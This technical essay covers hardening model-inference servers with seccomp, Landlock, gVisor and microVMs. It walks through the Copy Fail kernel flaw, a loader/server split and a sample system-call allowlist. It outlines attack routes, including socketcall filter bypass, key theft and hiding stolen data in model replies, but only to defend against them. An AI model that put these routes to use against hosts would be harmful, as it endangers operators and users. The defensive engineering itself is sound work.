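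A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each container its own Linux kernel, so hostile code that takes over this kernel still needs a second flaw to reach the host. MicroVMs use more memory and start more slowly than ordinary containers, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). Tan and colleagues also point out that microVMs have to run directly on a physical machine, whereas gVisor can run inside a rented virtual machine. Firecracker, which runs microVMs, lacks the usual way of sharing a host folder with the guest, so an operator has to supply model weights on a virtual disk.

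Virtual machines are a strong but imperfect barrier. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists a July 2026 escape from KVM, Linux's own virtual-machine software.

Published measurements of models in virtual machines mostly concern confidential computing. *EnclaveX* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 GPU in an ordinary and a confidential virtual machine, and reports a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% for text generation in the confidential one. Earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) identified data transfer between the CPU and the GPU as an important source of such overhead. Neither result gives the overhead of an ordinary virtual machine compared with a container.

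| Mechanism | Effect on permitted-call misuse | Effect on kernel exploitation | GPU support | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | Removes whole kinds of action, such as starting programs | Removes flaws behind refused calls | Works, but can't read the driver's commands | 51 nanoseconds per call; 0.1–9.9% on nine servers without models |
| Landlock | Limits files and TCP ports | Small | Works if the policy includes the device files | No figure for models |
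| Namespaces and dropped privileges | Hide files, processes and networks | Remove flaws that need special privileges; user namespaces can expose others | Work if the container includes the device files | No figure for models |
| gVisor | Depends on the files and network in the container | Large, except for the GPU driver | Supported NVIDIA drivers only | 2–5 milliseconds per connection and 20–40% on reads, for agents |
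| Small virtual machine | Depends on the files and network in the machine | Large | Needs a GPU, or a share of one, assigned to it | No figure for models in an ordinary one |

The first three mechanisms suit key theft better, and the last two suit kernel flaws better. An operator can combine them.

### Copy Fail in ordinary containers

To exploit Copy Fail, an attacker needs AF_ALG sockets, a type of cryptographic socket that few programs use. Im's team expected that disabling the faulty module would break "nothing measurable" on most systems. Yet Docker (2026) reports that its default container profiles allowed these sockets before version 29.4.3. Hostile code in an ordinary container could therefore exploit the flaw without special privileges. The attack left files on disk unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed it.

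The proper fix was a kernel update, but updates came slowly. Linux developers accepted the fix on 1 April 2026, and Im's team published the flaw on 29 April. On 27 May, Docker noted that Ubuntu still had no fixed kernel. An operator who had already removed AF_ALG sockets from a model server could have waited for the update.

Docker first tried to block the sockets with seccomp. The `socket` call passes the socket type as a plain number, so the filter could refuse this type and allow the rest. But Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which puts the same number behind a pointer, where the filter can't read it. Docker blocked `socketcall` completely in version 29.4.2, and many 32-bit programs lost their network connections, including the game software SteamCMD and Wine. Leaving the call open would have been unsafe, because a 64-bit program can switch to the 32-bit interface and use it.

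Version 29.4.3 restored `socketcall` and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems that check a request when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel knows the socket's type, whichever call the program used. The gap remains on machines that run neither system.

Ars Technica's *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* (2026) reports another flaw, Dirty Frag, that let containers and untrusted users become root. A profile that blocks only the sockets behind the last known flaw may not stop the next one. An allowlist based on what a server needs is more likely to, because it also blocks unneeded interfaces with no known flaws.

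### Restricting by phase

A model server needs many more permissions while it starts than while it answers requests. Giving up permissions in stages is called temporal specialization. With ordinary seccomp, a process can add stricter filters but cannot remove earlier ones, so the first filter must allow everything the process will need later.

Jia and colleagues changed seccomp so that a filter could track the program's current phase. This reduced the system calls available in the early phase by up to 55.4% compared with ordinary seccomp. The early phase matters more for models than for most servers, because malicious code in a model file often runs during loading, before the first request arrives. However, the change requires a modified kernel, and Rossi and colleagues note that the Linux developers did not adopt it.

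Rossi and colleagues obtained a similar effect on an unmodified kernel with SysComb, an eBPF tool that switches filters when a program reaches a chosen function. With filters that only tighten, the nine servers had on average 20.77% fewer calls available while serving than under a single filter. With a separate minimal filter for each phase, they had 35.22% fewer during start-up. SysComb can't be used directly on Python programs because it watches for functions in compiled code. An operator would have to find the matching places inside the Python interpreter.

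Two processes avoid the problem, because each has its own filter. Chrome is built this way. According to rahalkar.dev, the process that displays a web page can't open files or create sockets, and has to ask the main browser process to do both. For a model, the steps could be as follows:

1. A loader process starts in a container with the model's folder, no network and no secrets. It reads the artifact and rebuilds the weights.
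2. The loader writes the weights to shared memory as plain tensors, each with a name, a shape and a number type.
3. The server process, which never opens the artifact, checks each tensor against the shapes its own code expects. The matrix in `small.pt`, for example, would have to take up exactly 4,194,304 bytes.
4. The server prepares the GPU, compiles what it needs and answers a few test requests.
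5. The server gives up the right to start programs, create sockets and open most files. Only then does it accept outside requests.

Any hostile code in the artifact runs in the loader, which holds no keys and has no network access. The loader doesn't need a GPU, so the operator can leave out the GPU device files to keep the code from reaching the driver.

If the loader passed pickled Python objects to the server, the attack would run there instead. Before the server checks the tensors, it must make sure that the loader can no longer change the shared memory. Otherwise, it repeats the time-of-check to time-of-use error found in Diffusers. Sharing the memory instead of copying it avoids holding a 65-gigabyte model twice.

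Separating the loader from the server doesn't stop hostile code in the loader from altering the weights and so corrupting the model's answers. The separation also works only if the server has trustworthy code for the model's architecture. A SavedModel is itself a program that runs at inference, so its operations would have to run in the server. The server's final restrictions should still make an operation such as `ReadFile` fail when it tries to open the user's key.

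### A policy for one server

Consider a server that runs one fixed PyTorch language model on one NVIDIA GPU. Requests reach it through a proxy, which also checks passwords and handles encryption, so the server needs no secret of its own. After step 5, the server has this access:

- **Files:** it can read the Python installation, and read and write the GPU's three device files.
- **Addresses:** it accepts connections from the proxy on one port and can't make any.
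- **Calls:** it keeps those in the table, and every other call returns an error.

| Calls kept | Reason | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| `accept4`, `recvfrom`, `sendto`, `epoll_ctl`, `epoll_wait` | Receive requests and reply | A firewall admits only the proxy |
| `read`, `write`, `lseek`, `close` | Use open files and write logs | None |
| `openat`, `newfstatat` | Import Python modules late, map more GPU memory | Landlock limits what `openat` can open |
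| `mmap`, `munmap`, `mprotect` | Manage memory | Seccomp refuses requests for executable memory |
| `clone`, `futex` | Create and coordinate threads | Seccomp refuses new processes |
| `ioctl` | Control the GPU | None that reads the commands' data |
| `clock_gettime`, `getrandom`, `rt_sigreturn`, `exit_group` | Tell the time, get random numbers, handle signals, stop | None |

This is an illustration, and a real server would probably need a few more entries. The operator can find them by running the server with a profile that logs system calls without blocking any, as Kubernetes suggests.

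A seccomp filter can allow new threads and refuse new processes only if it can read the flag that distinguishes them. `clone` takes this flag as a plain argument, so the filter can check it. The newer `clone3` puts the flag behind a pointer, which seccomp can't follow, so the policy has to refuse every `clone3` call with an error that makes the C library fall back to `clone`.

The lists that Digregorio and colleagues made for loading and inference support blocking network connections, one of the strictest parts of the policy, because none of the published entries for PyTorch, Keras or TensorFlow allows one. The connections a server needs come from the software around the model, so the operator can restrict them without studying the model.

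### Testing it against three attacks

The five-call key theft fails at the first call because the key isn't in the container, and Landlock would block opening it if it were. The third and fourth calls, `socket` and `connect`, would also fail. Hostile code can still read whatever is in the server's own memory, so the encryption keys belong in the proxy.

The policy allows none of the system calls that set up the usual reverse shell. An attacker who has hijacked the server could still send instructions inside ordinary requests and have Python code carry them out. But that code can't start a program, open a user's file or contact another machine. It also can't plant a fake library, because it has only read access to the Python installation.

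The policy allows neither `socket` nor `socketcall`, so it blocks the kernel flaw Copy Fail. The filter also checks the processor interface, which prevents a process from bypassing this restriction through 32-bit system calls. The policy does not block Bad Epoll, because the server needs epoll to wait for requests. An attacker can also still reach a defect in the GPU driver through `ioctl`.

Rossi and colleagues' results show the same limit for older flaws. For 17 of the 45 kernel flaws they examined, the serving-phase filter protected more of the nine servers than a single filter did. For two old epoll flaws, the number of protected servers rose only from zero to two, and neither filter protected any server against a flaw reached through `write`. To contain flaws of this kind, the operator would have to run the whole server in gVisor or a virtual machine.

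None of the mechanisms in the comparison stops hostile code from hiding data in the replies that the server has to send. An attacker who controls the server could send it a request and receive another user's prompt, perhaps disguised as part of a normal answer. The system calls would be the same as for a legitimate reply. If the private key from the theft trace had been in memory, it could have fit in a single long answer.

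Limits on the length and number of replies make large thefts much slower. If each reply carried 4,000 characters of Base64, which encode 3,000 bytes of data, a 65-gigabyte model would take nearly 22 million replies. The same limits barely protect a prompt of a few hundred words. An operator can reduce that risk by running a separate server process for each customer, so that a hijacked process holds only one customer's prompts.

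### Objections from people who run servers

Upgrades can break a profile. According to rahalkar.dev, any update may bring in a new system call, and a profile that lists calls by name depends on details that most programmers never see, such as the C library's change from `open` to `openat`. The test suites that Rossi and colleagues used to build their filters covered 79.3% of the code on average, so the filters might also block a call that a rarely used function needs.

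An operator can avoid most surprises by keeping the profile with the container image it fits and retesting both when a library changes. Returning an error for a blocked call is less disruptive than killing the process, because many programs can continue after an error. For example, a library that tests for IPv6 by creating a socket would usually treat IPv6 as unavailable. Rules about actions should last longer than lists of names. Digregorio and colleagues found that their rules about actions needed no changes between framework versions.

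Compilation is harder to accommodate, because a framework may start a compiler or request executable memory, and the policy above blocks both. Compiling during start-up solves this for a model whose inputs always have the same few sizes. With more varied inputs, PyTorch may try to recompile when a new size arrives. The operator can pad inputs to sizes the server has already seen, run those requests with slower, uncompiled code, or compile in a separate process and restart the server with the result. None of these options works well for a researcher who changes the model every few minutes, and a virtual machine without secrets is probably a better choice there than a tight filter.

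The last objection is that developers turn off restrictions that interfere with their work. Kubernetes makes this easy. It runs containers without a seccomp profile unless an operator enables the default one on each node or requests a profile explicitly. Its documentation lists running unconfined as the first solution for workloads that fail under the default profile, and writing a custom profile as the third.

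Some of that resistance comes from blaming the sandbox for other faults. About 13% of Tencent's tasks failed even in an ordinary container, and without that comparison the engineers might have blamed gVisor for all those failures. Kubernetes recommends enabling the default profile on a few nodes first and testing workloads there, which would expose real conflicts before they affect the other nodes.

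Developers are also less likely to notice some restrictions than others. A server with a fixed model doesn't need a private key or a route to the internet, even after a library upgrade or a change of compiler. Operators who lack the time to maintain a list of system calls can still remove both.
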